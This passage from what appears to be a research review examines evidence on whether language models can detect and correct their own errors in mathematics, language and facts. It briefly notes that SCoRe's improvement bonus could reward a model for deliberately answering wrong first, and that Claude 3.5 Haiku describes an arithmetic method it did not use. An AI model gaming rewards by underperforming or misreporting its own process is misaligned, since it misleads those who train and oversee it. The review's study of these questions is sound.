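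The fine-tuning results suggest that detecting errors takes much less training than correcting them. A tiny adjustment to a model trained only on correct solutions was enough to read from its activations, with 99% accuracy, whether a quantity could be calculated yet. LoRA, which also changes few weights, did not teach the same model to correct itself. Full fine-tuning did, but it took as many tokens as the original training. Ye and colleagues conclude that detection is easy, while correction is a different skill from error-free reasoning and belongs in the first stage of training.

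The 99% figure makes detection look easier than it was because it covers all the quantities in a problem, including many the model would never have chosen. When the model chose a wrong quantity, the probe flagged it only about 60% of the time. The researchers also tried going back a step whenever the probe flagged an error and letting the model choose again, which raised accuracy only from 78% to 80%. A perfect detector did much better, so the probe's missed errors and false alarms partly explain the small gain.

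These models struggled to self-correct because they lacked practice, but giving them that practice took substantial training. The results don't explain why Fronsdal's fine-tuning failed, because Fronsdal used LoRA to teach error detection, which Ye and colleagues found models could learn with little training.

### Rewarding the second attempt

In *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*, Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) worked with finished models from Google. Gemini 1.5 Flash solved 52.6% of 500 MATH problems on its first attempt but only 41.4% after reviewing its answers. The researchers first tried supervised fine-tuning, training Gemini to imitate examples it had written itself.

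The STaR method kept only the reviews in which Gemini turned a wrong answer into a right one. Pair-SFT matched wrong answers with right answers to the same problem. The researchers also tried adding examples in which both answers were right. In the table, f is again the share of wrong answers fixed and b the share of right answers spoiled, both calculated from the published figures.

| Training | First answer | After review | f | b |
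|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.6% | 41.4% | 10% | 30% |
| STaR | 55.4% | 41.2% | 12% | 35% |
| STaR with right-to-right examples | 53.6% | 54.0% | 6% | 4% |
| Pair-SFT | 52.4% | 54.2% | 11% | 7% |
| Pair-SFT with right-to-right examples | 55.0% | 55.0% | 0% | 0% |
| SCoRe | 60.0% | 64.4% | 14.5% | 2% |

STaR trained the model only on cases where a change was needed, and the model kept changing right answers. With the extra examples, Pair-SFT taught the model never to turn a right answer into a wrong one or a wrong one into a right one. Kumar and colleagues use the term "behaviour collapse" for this result, in which a model learns to give its best first answer and then leave it alone. That strategy earns as much reward on the training problems as real correction does.

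They also found a distribution shift. The training examples contain the untrained model's mistakes, but the trained model makes different ones. During training, the model became better at correcting a fixed set of old answers and worse at correcting its new ones. The same happened with computer programs. After Pair-SFT, Gemini 1.0 Pro repaired 60% of faulty programs written by another model, up from 47%. But reviewing its own programs, which had raised its accuracy by 3.0 points before training, now lowered it by 1.8 points.

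Kumar and colleagues designed SCoRe (Self-Correction via Reinforcement Learning) to avoid both problems. In reinforcement learning, the model practises on its own current answers and receives a reward according to the result, which deals with the distribution shift. To prevent collapse, SCoRe has two stages. The first rewards only the second answer, and penalises the model if its first answers drift away from those of the untrained model. The model can then earn more only by revising better. The second stage rewards both answers and adds a bonus for improvement:

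bonus = α × (score of second answer − score of first answer)

Each score is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and α is a positive constant, ideally above 1. With α = 2, changing a wrong answer to a right one brings a bonus of 2, changing a right answer to a wrong one brings a penalty of 2, and leaving the score unchanged brings neither.

This bonus could train a model to get its first answer wrong on purpose. If training credits the bonus to the whole exchange, a wrong answer followed by a right one scores 3, while two right answers score only 2. There is little sign that this happened, since first answers on MATH were right 60.0% of the time both with and without the bonus.

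Kumar and colleagues report that SCoRe improved self-correction by 15.6 points on MATH and by 9.1 on HumanEval, a set of programming problems. These figures measure how much the training changed the effect of review on accuracy. On MATH, review lowered the model's accuracy by 11.2 points before the training and raised it by 4.4 points afterward.

Most of the improvement on MATH came from the model changing fewer correct answers to wrong ones during review. This happened on 15.8% of all problems before training and 1.4% after, which accounts for 14.4 of the 15.6 points gained. The other 1.2 points came from correcting more wrong answers. The review prompt began by warning that "there might be an error in the solution above", so the model may largely have learned to take that warning less seriously. Reinforcement learning on first answers alone reduced the accuracy lost in review from 11.2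 points to 2.4, so over half of the improvement required no practice at reviewing.

The HumanEval results are better evidence of correction. After training, the share of wrong programs that Gemini fixed rose from 17% to 32%, while its first-attempt accuracy fell slightly, from 53.7% to 52.4%. Training therefore improved correction without improving first attempts, as Claim 1 predicts, though HumanEval has only 164 problems.

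A further test on MATH suggests that SCoRe's reviews do more than add extra attempts. A majority vote over 32 solutions per problem raised accuracy by 7.4 points. When 16 of the 32 were first attempts and the other 16 were reviews of them, the gain was 10.5 points. SCoRe needs an answer key only during training, so these corrections are intrinsic. They are modest, since the model left more than 85% of its wrong answers on MATH uncorrected.

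### Checking without a reward for checking

DeepSeek found that a model can start checking its work even when the reward depends only on the final result. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) reports that the company trained R1-Zero, the forerunner of R1, directly from a base model, rewarding it only for correct answers and for following the required format. As training went on, the model wrote longer responses and solved more problems. It also began to reconsider what it had written, often after words such as "wait" or "alternatively". DeepSeek's researchers called this an "aha moment".

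The training method helps explain how this can happen. R1-Zero wrote a group of solutions to each problem, and each solution received a score relative to the group:

advantage = (reward − average reward of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group's rewards

If two of eight solutions are right and earn 1 each while the others earn 0, the right ones get an advantage of about +1.7 and the wrong ones about −0.6. Training then makes every word of a solution more or less likely in proportion to that solution's advantage. If solutions with a check are right more often than those without, checks will become more common, even though only right answers are rewarded. A check that never changes the answer becomes neither more nor less likely on average, so this reward does little to remove useless checks.

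R1-Zero is the clearest example of checking that arose in this way. The finished R1 was trained with a mix of methods. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey updated since its first release, reports that DeepSeek alternated reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning, including one round on about 800,000 examples. Many smaller reasoning models learned to write "wait" by imitating R1's output.

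The result fits the evidence that base models already contain signals related to backtracking. Rewarding correct answers can make a behaviour more common only if the model already produces it sometimes. But a model can write "wait" without catching a mistake, so such words alone are weak evidence against Claim 3.

### How often reflection changes the answer

In *First Try Matters*, Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025) measured what reasoning models gain by continuing after they have found an answer. They collected 3,427 solutions to competition-style mathematics problems from each of eight models with 7 to 685 billion parameters. Another language model marked every point where a solution reached a possible answer, and people judged 94% of a sample of these marks correct. The researchers counted everything after the first possible answer as reflection.

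Over 90% of reflections left the answer unchanged, and in most cases fewer than 2% changed a wrong answer to a right one. Reflection took up 17% to 48% of the tokens, depending on the model, and raised accuracy by 1.4 to 3.5 points. The models reflected more on easy problems than on hard ones. Kang and colleagues conclude that reflection mainly confirms the first answer.

These percentages understate what reflection does, because most first answers were right, and confirming a right answer is what a good checker should do. A better measure is the share of wrong first answers that reflection put right. Kang and colleagues also tested a small detector that stopped Qwen3-8B at its first answer, and their results allow a rough estimate:

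| Problems | Stopped at first answer | Full reasoning | Net share of errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 94.4% | 97.4% | 54% |
| AMC | 90.0% | 93.0% | 30% |
| AIME 2024 | 77.9% | 82.1% | 19% |
| AIME 2025 | 65.0% | 70.8% | 17% |
| OlympiadBench | 76.9% | 80.2% | 14% |

By this measure, continuing removed over half of the errors on the easiest set and about a sixth on the hardest sets. These estimates are probably too high, because the detector sometimes stopped the model too soon, but the model was still doing some useful checking. Stopping lost an average of 3.8 points, more than reflection contributed for any of the eight models in the main analysis.

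The study also leaves out corrections that a model makes before its first answer. If a model abandons a wrong formula halfway through and starts again, Kang and colleagues count this as part of the first try. First answers came later on hard problems, so uncounted corrections are most likely there.

Their stronger evidence comes from training experiments, in which they fine-tuned two ordinary models on solutions by two reasoning models, cutting the solutions off after the first, second or up to the sixth time an answer appeared. With equal numbers of training tokens, models trained on solutions with six appearances were on average 4.05 points more accurate than those trained on solutions with one. Better first answers accounted for 3.75 of those points and reflection for only 0.3. Examples with more reflection apparently taught the models mainly to get the first answer right, perhaps because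 they showed several approaches to each problem.

They then varied how many of the examples contained a real correction, from none to all. After a wrong answer, the next answer was right about 5% of the time in Llama 3.1 8B and 4% in Qwen2.5 7B, whatever the mixture. The distribution shift that Kumar and colleagues described could explain this, since the examples showed another model correcting its own mistakes.

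Reinforcement learning produced a similar pattern. In a 7-billion-parameter model, it raised the accuracy of first answers by 7.7 points and the gain from reflection by 0.1 points. In a 32-billion-parameter model, the increases were 4.6 and 0.3 points. Both models could already reason at length before this training, so the results provide little evidence about how reflection first develops. They suggest that once a model can reflect, rewarding correct answers mostly improves its first answers.

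### Training a model only to judge its own solutions

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested Claim 1 directly in *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners*. For each of three sizes of Qwen2.5 (1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters), they trained one copy to solve problems and another to judge solutions.

Both copies trained for 1,000 steps on the same mathematics problems. The first received a reward when its final answer was right. The second also wrote solutions, but was rewarded only for judging them. An automatic checker labelled each solution right or wrong, and the second copy received a reward if it gave the same verdict without seeing the label. Half of the solutions in each batch were right and half wrong, so it could not do well by always giving the same verdict.

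Chen and colleagues used six sets of mathematics problems to test solving ability. The table gives judging accuracy on solutions written by another model, a 7-billion-parameter version of R1.

| Model | Solving, after training to solve | Solving, after training to judge | Judging, before training | Judging, after training to solve | Judging, after training to judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 20.2% | 21.7% | 45.6% | 46.0% | 62.3% |
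| 3B | 28.5% | 29.5% | 59.8% | 55.2% | 65.7% |
| 7B | 38.9% | 38.4% | 64.5% | 68.8% | 69.5% |

Chen and colleagues report that learning to judge answers improves a model's solving about as much as practice at solving does, but learning to solve does little for its judging. The models that learned to judge also wrote shorter solutions, and the 7-billion-parameter one used about a quarter as many tokens as its counterpart. The researchers attribute this to the model checking only when needed, but another possible reason is that its training never rewarded long solutions.

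The results for the smaller models support the first half of the asymmetry, but those for the largest do not. The largest model's judging improved by 4.4 points when it trained to solve, nearly as much as the 5.0 points it gained when it trained to judge. With only three models, we can't tell whether the asymmetry disappears as models grow. The table covers only judgements of another model's work, but the researchers saw the same asymmetry when the smallest model judged its own solutions.

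Training to solve may also have barely improved the smallest model's judging because it barely improved its solving. When Chen and colleagues took a majority vote over many answers, this model scored 52.2% on MATH-500 before any training, 54.2% after training to solve and 55.2% after training to judge. Voting can hide some improvement in single answers, but these gains are small. Training to judge therefore had to improve this model only slightly to match the results of training to solve.

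The second half of the asymmetry may have a simple explanation. Models often check a solution by solving the problem again, as the *S²R* experiments found. Rewarding correct verdicts would then also reward good solving, whereas a model can practise solving without judging anything. On this account, solving is a part of judging rather than a separate process.

Chen and colleagues discarded every training problem that the model failed on every attempt, so their experiment can't test whether a model can judge solutions to problems it can't solve. This limits the support that the result might seem to give Claim 2 by suggesting that judging takes everything that solving takes and more.

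Training the smallest model to judge solutions had benefits that training it to solve problems did not. Adding the judge-trained version's verdicts to a vote based on how often each answer appeared raised accuracy by 1.2 to 3.4 points on three of four problem sets. Adding the other two versions' verdicts mostly made no difference or lowered accuracy. In another test, GPT-4.1 planted errors in partial solutions, and the judge-trained version recovered from them more often than the others did. This test is weaker evidence than the vote because planted errors are easier to catch than natural ones.

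Alternating between the two kinds of training worked best. It gave average accuracies of 22.7%, 29.4% and 40.3% for the three models, 0.9 to 2.5 points higher than training only to solve problems. Mixing both rewards within each step was less effective and made the largest model worse. The gains from alternating are useful, but Chen and colleagues tested only small models.

### Correcting the same mathematics in Korean

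A model that can correct a mistake in one language but not in another probably doesn't lack the mathematical understanding to correct it. In *Do LLMs Need Inherent Reasoning Before Reinforcement Learning?*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked models to correct students' faulty solutions. Llama 3.1 8B reached the right answer in 68% of cases in English and 35% in Korean. Its accuracy at solving GSM8K problems fell less, from 79% in English to 57% in Korean.

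Reinforcement learning alone barely helped. Kim and colleagues rewarded correct answers and the required format, then gave each model 100 problems from each collection that it had previously got wrong, along with its wrong solutions. They next tried a small amount of fine-tuning before the reinforcement learning, adjusting only the 100 early-layer neurons (individual units in the network) that mattered most for processing Korean. They used at most 1,000 training examples, each a worked correction that began in English, moved into a mixture of the two languages and ended in Korean. The table shows how often the models corrected themselves.

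| Model | GSM8K, reinforcement learning only | GSM8K, fine-tuning first | MATH, reinforcement learning only | MATH, fine-tuning first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4% | 60% | 6% | 71% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 7% | 53% | 10% | 70% |
| Qwen3 8B | 2% | 4% | 29% | 68% |

Kim and colleagues conclude that the fine-tuning connected Korean text to reasoning abilities that the models already had in English. Such large changes from so little training are the best evidence in these experiments that a model can fail to correct itself even when it has the understanding to do so. But the training examples were corrections, so they may have taught the habit of correcting as well as the link between languages.

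The fine-tuning also affected solving and correcting differently. Before any reinforcement learning, it raised Llama's accuracy on Korean GSM8K to 75%, close to the English level, but raised its success at correcting students' work only to 43%, far below its 68% in English. This partly supports Claim 1, because the fine-tuning examples were all about correction but helped solving more.

Qwen3 8B is an odd exception on GSM8K. Kim and colleagues suggest that it solves most of these problems without needing to correct anything, but the test used only problems it had failed. The model may have ignored the faulty solution and started over, which would not look like a correction.

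### The case for metacognition as a trainable skill

Seth Herd (2026), in *Human-like metacognitive skills will reduce LLM slop and aid alignment and capabilities*, argues more broadly that language models lack skills rather than understanding. People learn to stop and ask whether a line of thought is working, or whether a result needs checking. With practice these habits become automatic, so people rarely notice or write about them. Models are therefore trained on text that contains many examples of reasoning but few of how people manage it. Herd thinks this accounts for much of the gap between what models know and how reliably they work, and expects developers to narrow or close it soon.

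On this view, much of the skill lies in checking at the right moment. Kang and colleagues' finding that models reflect more on easy problems than on hard ones is consistent with this. *Cognitive Foundations for Reasoning and Their Manifestation in LLMs*, a November 2025 paper that Herd cites, also fits. It compared the reasoning of 18 models with recordings of people thinking aloud. The models could monitor and evaluate their work but often failed to do so when it would have helped, and they repeated checks they had already made. Prompting them to use the right kind of thinking helped in some cases and hurt almost as often.

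Herd also cites *Double-Checker*, a 2025 study in which reasoning models tended to repeat their errors when they criticised their own work. A modest amount of training in criticism produced large gains on hard mathematics. Together with SCoRe and the Korean study, this supports the claim that self-correction is trainable, but success depends on what the training rewards or demonstrates. Kang and colleagues added thousands of real corrections to their training data, which did not change how often models corrected themselves. Herd also points to *AbstentionBench* (2025), where reasoning models were often worse than ordinary ones at declining to answer unanswerable questions.

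Herd concedes that reinforcement learning may mostly select skills that a model already has. If people rarely write down how they manage their thinking, there may be few such skills to select. One reader proposed recording skilled people thinking aloud as they work, which would supply the missing examples.

Another reader objected that better metacognition would not stop a model from producing convincing nonsense if its training rewards pleasing people. Such a model might catch more of its errors in code, where tests expose them, and only slightly more in conversation. Herd agreed that this incentive would remain. The experiments in this section can't settle the point, because nearly all of them used mathematics or programming, where an automatic checker can score the model's answers during training.

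## Tests of whether models can judge the language and facts they produce

Fronsdal thought that self-correction might require a better understanding of language as well as of mathematics. Language is harder to test, because a poem or a summary has no answer key. Most researchers have instead compared how well a model scores at producing something, such as a rhyming poem or the name of a capital city, with how well it scores at judging, explaining or applying the same kind of material. If Claim 2 is right, models should often be good at producing such material but bad at judging it.

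A model's scores for producing answers and for judging them are hard to compare, because a guess is almost never right on an open question but is right 50% of the time on a yes-or-no question. A model that knows 40% of a set of facts and guesses about the rest will answer 40% of open questions correctly and, with the same knowledge, judge 70% of statements correctly. The judging score also depends on how plausible the experimenter makes the wrong answers.

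### Writing a text and answering questions about it

In *The Generative AI Paradox*, West, Lu and colleagues (2023) tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on 13 sets of language tasks, including dialogue, summaries and commonsense questions. In one kind of test, the model wrote a response and separately picked the right response from a list. Crowd workers rated the written responses and did the picking task themselves. At least one of the models beat people at writing but did worse than people at picking on 10 of the 13 sets, and both models did so on seven.

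In the other kind of test, models answered multiple-choice questions about their own text. For example, a model wrote an article to match a given summary, then chose the best summary of that article from several options. The researchers used only texts that people had judged correct. The models still made frequent errors, and people did better on the same questions.

The hypothesis behind the paradox compares models with people. For a given task, let g be a score for generating, u a score for understanding and ε a sizeable margin. Then

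g(human) = g(model) ⟹ u(human) − u(model) > ε

This result does not show whether a model judges worse than it produces. Suppose people write a good response 85% of the time and pick the right one 95% of the time. A model that scores 90% on both would fit the paradox, yet it judges as well as it writes. The result is therefore weak evidence for Claim 2. It is slightly stronger evidence for Claim 1, because skill at picking was less closely related to skill at writing across tasks in GPT-4 than in people.

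GPT-4 always chose the right summary when the wrong ones were off topic, but only 19% of the time when they were subtly wrong. People stayed accurate in both cases. This is a weakness in GPT-4, but rejecting decoys that someone else carefully built is a different task from spotting its own mistakes. Neither kind of test asked a model to find an error in something it had written.

### Explaining a concept and applying it

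*Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) begins with exams for people. An exam can test understanding with a few questions because people misunderstand things in a limited number of ways. Someone who thinks a haiku has lines of five, eight and five syllables will get every haiku wrong in the same way.

"Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models" represents an interpretation of a concept as a function f that labels each relevant piece of text valid or invalid. The correct interpretation is f*. A keystone is a minimal set of questions that a person could answer correctly only if their interpretation were f*. A model has "potemkin understanding", named after the fake villages of Russian legend, if it answers the keystone correctly but its own f differs from f* on other text. Exams built for people are valid for models only if models misunderstand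 concepts in the same ways people do.

The researchers treated a correct definition as evidence of understanding and tested seven models on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. They then had to classify examples as fitting the concept or not, write examples under given constraints, and edit examples so that they did or did not fit. After a correct definition, the reported failure rates were 55% for classifying and 40% each for writing and editing.

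Mancoridis and colleagues doubled the first figure so that random guessing would score 100%, so the models actually misclassified about 28% of the examples. The models judged examples better than they wrote them on the raw figures, but worse after the adjustment for guessing. Because the result depends on this adjustment and the two tasks used different examples, the study can't show which ability was stronger.

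The most serious objection in the LessWrong post *Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper* is that the study has no human baseline. Students often memorise a definition that they can't apply, so a definition may be a poor keystone even for people. The post also criticises the doubling, but wrongly halves all three rates when only the classification rate had been doubled. Its author still thinks people would fail less often than the models did, which seems likely.

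Mancoridis and colleagues anticipated part of this. In a simulation, they credited a model with passing the keystone only if it defined the concept and also classified several examples correctly. This stricter requirement improved performance on further examples only modestly.

Their best-known example points the other way on Claim 2. GPT-4o correctly explained that in an ABAB rhyme scheme the first line rhymes with the third and the second with the fourth. When asked to complete a poem whose first line ended in "out", it ended the third line with "soft". It then correctly answered, when asked, that the two words do not rhyme. The researchers rightly present this as incoherence, but the model also detected an error it had just made.

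In a broader test of incoherence, each model wrote an example or a deliberate non-example of a concept, then judged in a separate query which of the two it was. Without the doubling, GPT-4o contradicted itself in 32% of cases and the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 in only 2%. Self-agreement is a poor measure of checking, though, because a model that approves everything it writes would look perfectly coherent. R1 had failed 39% of the constrained writing tasks, and if its error rate was similar here, it approved almost all of its errors. The writing was probably easier this time, so we can't say how many it missed.

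In a further test, models wrote new questions on topics where they had already answered correctly, answered them both correctly and with deliberate slight errors, and then graded the answers. About 31% of the grades didn't match whether the answer was meant to be correct. R1 did worse than the ordinary model DeepSeek-V3 (25% against 19%), although it had been more coherent in the first test. The LessWrong post describes this as puzzling. One possible explanation is that reasoning models write harder questions.

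### Judging grammar

Researchers can make a more precise comparison for grammar, because they can measure what a model tends to write without asking it anything. A model assigns a probability to every sentence. If it gives "The cats are asleep" a higher probability than "The cats is asleep", it is more likely to write the grammatical version.

Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, compared these probabilities with the models' stated judgements. (This is a different Song from the one behind *Mind the Gap*.) They tested 21 open models of 1.5 to 405 billion parameters on about 1,000 pairs of sentences, each with one grammatical and one ungrammatical member. The first measure of a model's preference was

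direct preference = log P(grammatical sentence) − log P(ungrammatical sentence)

For the second, they asked the model in eight different ways which sentence was better, or whether a sentence was acceptable, and recorded how strongly it favoured each answer.

Both methods gave high accuracy. Models under 70 billion parameters did better by the probability measure, and larger ones did better when asked. But the two methods agreed only weakly, with a Cohen's kappa of about 0.25, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

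Error detection needs two accurate methods that agree only weakly. If each method picks the grammatical sentence 90% of the time, a kappa of 0.25 implies that they share only about a third of their errors. A model's stated judgement would then be right in about two thirds of the cases where its probabilities favour the wrong sentence. In Fleming and Daw's terms, the two readings are far from identical. This supports a modest version of Claim 1, though the study did not try to use one method to correct the other.

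A model's answers might match its probabilities simply because both are mostly right about English, so the researchers then tested whether model A's answers predict A's probabilities better than they predict those of a very similar model B. The most similar models were copies of OLMo that differed only in the random numbers used to start training.

The more alike two models were, the better one's answers predicted the other's probabilities. A model's answers predicted its own probabilities no better than this pattern would lead us to expect. In a second experiment, models chose which of two words better continued a text, and the result was the same. Some of the texts were nonsense sentences or random strings of words, where no answer is correct and a shared knowledge of English can't explain much of the agreement.

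When these models judge a sentence, they seem to be judging English rather than examining anything of their own, so on this evidence their judgements are not higher-order in the philosopher's sense. They could still catch errors, as another competent reader's judgements could. The models had to answer at once with "1" or "2", and the researchers accept that larger closed models might behave differently.

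*Looking Inward* (Binder, Chua and colleagues, 2024) had reached a more positive conclusion. After fine-tuning, its models predicted features of their own responses, such as the second character, better than other models trained on the same facts could. Song, Mahowald and Hu reply that the effect needed special training and that the comparison did not control for how similar the models were. Binder and colleagues also report that on some features, mostly of longer responses, the models did no better than always guessing the most common behaviour. The models also had no advantage in predicting whether a hint or a follow-up question would sway their own answers, which would help a model asked to review its work.

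*Large Linguistic Models*, by Beguš, Dąbkowski and Rhodes, is more positive about models' ability to analyse language. The researchers asked models to do a linguist's tasks, such as drawing the tree structure of a sentence and working out the rules behind a pattern of sounds. OpenAI's o1, an early reasoning model, did far better than the others, and the researchers suggest that writing out its reasoning helped. The two studies are compatible, because a linguist can analyse a sentence in a foreign language without special access to how a native speaker produced it, and o1 may analyse English in much the same way.

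### Improving an answer without recognising the better one

Qi, Liu and colleagues (2024) tested whether a model must notice something wrong with an answer before it can improve it. Their paper, *Is Moral Self-correction An Innate Capability of Large Language Models?*, used Mistral 7B, a small open model, and looked at stereotyped and toxic language.

The stereotype questions describe a situation and ask something the text doesn't reveal, such as which of two people has trouble keeping a job, so the right answer is always that the question can't be answered. On questions about age, Mistral chose that answer 59% of the time. An instruction to avoid bias raised this to 87%, and adding written reasoning raised it to 99%. On the toxicity test, a similar instruction cut the average toxicity score of the model's text from 0.070 to 0.036.

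Qi and colleagues then tested whether the model could tell better answers from worse. They showed Mistral two responses from different rounds of the same correction process and asked which was less toxic, or whether they were equally toxic. With four of the six correction methods, Mistral was right less often than the process had succeeded in making responses less toxic. They also asked the model which of two groups people generally stereotype. Showing it its earlier correction made it worse at this for four of six kinds of bias. They conclude that models can correct their responses without recognising which are better.

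The comparison for toxicity is not quite fair. Correction counted as successful if the last response was less toxic than the first, but the model had to choose between two responses picked at random, which may have been almost equally toxic. The stereotype test measures knowledge of society more than the ability to judge an answer. In some of the correction methods, Mistral received feedback from a DeepSeek model, so it did not have to detect problems itself.

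Even so, the main conclusion is plausible, because these tasks hardly require models to detect errors. When the right answer is always "cannot answer", a model can get a perfect score by switching to it every time, whether or not it notices an error. Toxicity tasks are similar, because making every response milder does little harm. *Discourse Heuristics* similarly found that models fixed stereotyped answers that they had misdiagnosed.

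A blanket change of this kind would work badly on arithmetic or factual questions, where the right answer varies and most first answers may already be correct. A model therefore needs to detect errors before correcting them only when a needless change can do harm. The corrections were also fragile. When Qi and colleagues added a sentence of weak evidence pointing towards one group, the corrected model did worse than the uncorrected baseline in nearly 45% of 36 comparisons.

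### Confirming facts and recalling them

Davidson and colleagues, who found that models learn to confirm an invented fact before they can produce it, also tested commercial models on real closing values of the S&P 500 share index, basketball scores and winning lottery numbers from 2002 to 2024. They chose these facts because the amount written about them varies widely, from a great deal on share prices to very little on old lottery draws. Each model had to produce the fact, accept a correct statement of it and reject an altered one, such as a score a few points off.

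Davidson and colleagues report gaps of 18 to 39 percentage points between judging and producing, with the widest gaps in the smallest models. These gaps are not adjusted for guessing, so the last column of the table below shows how well each model would judge if it recognised only the facts it could produce and guessed about the others.

| Model | Facts produced | Statements judged correctly | Expected from recall plus guessing |
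|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.4 | 45% | 73% | 73% |
| GPT 5.4 mini | 30% | 63% | 65% |
| GPT 5.4 nano | 0% | 39% | 50% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 65% | 83% | 83% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 62% | 82% | 81% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 36% | 67% | 68% |

The match is close for every model except GPT 5.4 nano, which did worse than guessing. On average, these results give no sign that the models could recognise more facts than they could recall. The gap widens in smaller models mostly because weaker models have more left to guess.

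For some facts, models judge better than recall and guessing would allow, though the averages don't show it. For basketball games around 2013, GPT 5.4 produced the score half the time, but accepted 80% of correct scores and rejected 88% of altered ones. Its average accuracy of 84% is above the 75% expected if it recalled half the scores and guessed on the rest. Davidson and colleagues argue that such an advantage appears when a model has seen a fact often enough to recognise it but too seldom to recall it. Their training experiments are stronger evidence for this, because in those they controlled how often the models saw each fact.

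Extra reasoning barely affected overall accuracy, but it made the GPT models more likely to accept statements as correct. At a higher reasoning setting, GPT 5.4 mini accepted 91% of correct statements, up from 71%, but rejected only 43% of altered ones, down from 54%. A model reviewing its own answers at that setting would approve more of its mistakes. GPT 5.4 nano often declined to produce a fact that it was unlikely to get right, but it never declined to judge one.

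A model's judgments can also lag behind what it produces. In one experiment, Davidson and colleagues taught models an invented fact, such as the cure for an imaginary disease, and then retrained them on sentences that gave a different answer. The models began to produce the new answer and almost stopped producing the old one, but they confirmed both when asked.

They tested for the same effect using the weekly Billboard chart of popular songs. Models were more likely to reject a random song from the top ten than one that had held the given position a week earlier or later. So a model that mistakenly gives an out-of-date answer may well approve it on review.

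Retraining changed what the models produced but left much of their judgement unchanged, which looks like good evidence by the test set out for Claim 1. But a single memory could also explain this result, just as it could explain the order in which models learn facts. This would happen if both the old and new answers were strong enough to get a "yes" and the new one was stronger.

### One scale of understanding or several abilities

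Claim 2, which assumes that judging ranks above producing, fails as a general rule about language, though it may hold for particular tasks. For language and facts, the order depends on the material. Models recognise some half-learned facts they can't recall, and GPT-4o could reject a rhyme it had just written. But GPT-4 wrote good summaries and was easily fooled by subtly wrong ones, and retrained models stopped giving old answers they still endorsed. Davidson and colleagues suggest treating factual, computational and aesthetic judgement as separate cases, and consider it an open question why the gap between judging and producing runs in different directions.

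Queloz and Beckmann (2026), in *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding*, argue that we should not expect a fixed order among the abilities to do something, explain it and spot errors in it. In people, these abilities usually go together, so a teacher can reasonably infer one from another. In a language model, each ability may rely on different internal mechanisms. Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 by combining a rough estimate of the total with a separate calculation of the last digit. When asked how it got the answer, it describes carrying the one, as taught in school. Both methods are sound, but the model didn't use the one it described.

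They read the ABAB example in the same way and object to calling it an illusion of understanding. GPT-4o could state the rule and recognise a breach of it, so it had some real knowledge of the rule, but that knowledge did not control what it wrote. The relevant mechanism might have been inactive, wrongly applied or outweighed by less reliable ones, and we can't tell which from the poem alone. In one case they cite, models failed to balance brackets because unreliable mechanisms overwhelmed reliable ones. Strengthening the reliable ones raised accuracy from about zero to nearly 100%.

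This is a good reason not to treat every failure as support for Claim 3, but it also makes claims of understanding hard to refute from outside, since almost any failure could occur despite a sound mechanism. Queloz and Beckmann deal with this partly by separating the depth of a model's understanding, which is how accurate and general the mechanism is, from its hold, which is how reliably the mechanism governs the output. Successes should be interpreted with the same caution. For example, they describe a version of GPT-2 that classified film reviews well by relying on the actors' names.

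For Claim 1, the language tests offer more evidence that producing and judging language are separate abilities than that models have a separate faculty for examining themselves. Models' performance at the two often differs, but Song, Mahowald and Hu found no sign that a model judges its own language using knowledge that a near-identical model would lack. For self-correction, a model's judgment must also affect what it writes. GPT-4o could tell that "out" and "soft" don't rhyme, but only when asked.

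## Evidence from mathematical work by current systems

Some models recognise their errors only when asked to check, so developers of mathematical systems make the check automatic. The system writes a proof, criticises it and revises it, often over many rounds. Proofs are a hard test of this procedure because one false step can invalidate a long argument.

### From school problems to open problems

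In March 2024, Fronsdal's small model could not tell right solutions to school problems from wrong ones. On 25 July 2024, according to *From Solvers to Research* (2026), Google DeepMind announced that its AI had reached silver-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), the leading contest for pre-university students. The contest sets six problems that require full proofs.

General-purpose reasoning models were still poor at proofs in early 2025. *Proof or Bluff?* (2025) evaluated 11 of the best on full solutions to that year's USA Mathematical Olympiad and found "substantial limitations" in their ability to write rigorous proofs. Such models already did very well in contests that mark only the final answer, where a flawed argument that reaches the right number still gets full marks.

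*Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (2025) notes that an advanced version of Google's Gemini officially reached gold-medal standard at the IMO in July 2025. Such results were only partly due to better models. *Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification* (2026) describes a procedure of repeated checking and revision that solved five of the six 2025 problems with models such as Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok-4 and GPT-5, far more than the models solved without it. The procedure also gave the models extra attempts, so the improvement can't all be attributed to checking.

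AI then began to solve research problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for decades. On 20 May 2026 OpenAI announced that a general-purpose model had disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, which dates from 1946 and concerns how many pairs among n points in a plane can lie one unit apart. OpenAI published ten more results on 1 August and 722 papers on 6 October. Its models also proved that solutions to the Navier-Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, can blow up.

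On 26 October both OpenAI and Anthropic announced refutations of the Exponential Time Hypothesis. This 1999 conjecture concerns 3-SAT, the satisfiability problem in which each condition involves three variables. Trying every setting of n variables takes 2^n attempts, and the conjecture was that no method could avoid this kind of exponential growth.

### Training a model to criticise its own proofs

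*DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) is DeepSeek's detailed account of how one such system checks its work. It reports that models rewarded for correct final answers had not learned to judge proofs and often accepted ones with obvious flaws. This gives Claim 1 some support, since the models' ability to check proofs had lagged behind their ability to solve problems.

The researchers therefore began by training a verifier, a model that reads a proof, lists its faults in ordinary language and gives it a score. A complete and rigorous proof scores 1, a sound one with minor errors or omissions scores 0.5, and a fatally flawed one scores 0. They collected 17,503 contest problems, had an earlier model write proofs and asked mathematicians to score a sample. Reinforcement learning then rewarded the verifier for agreeing with the mathematicians:

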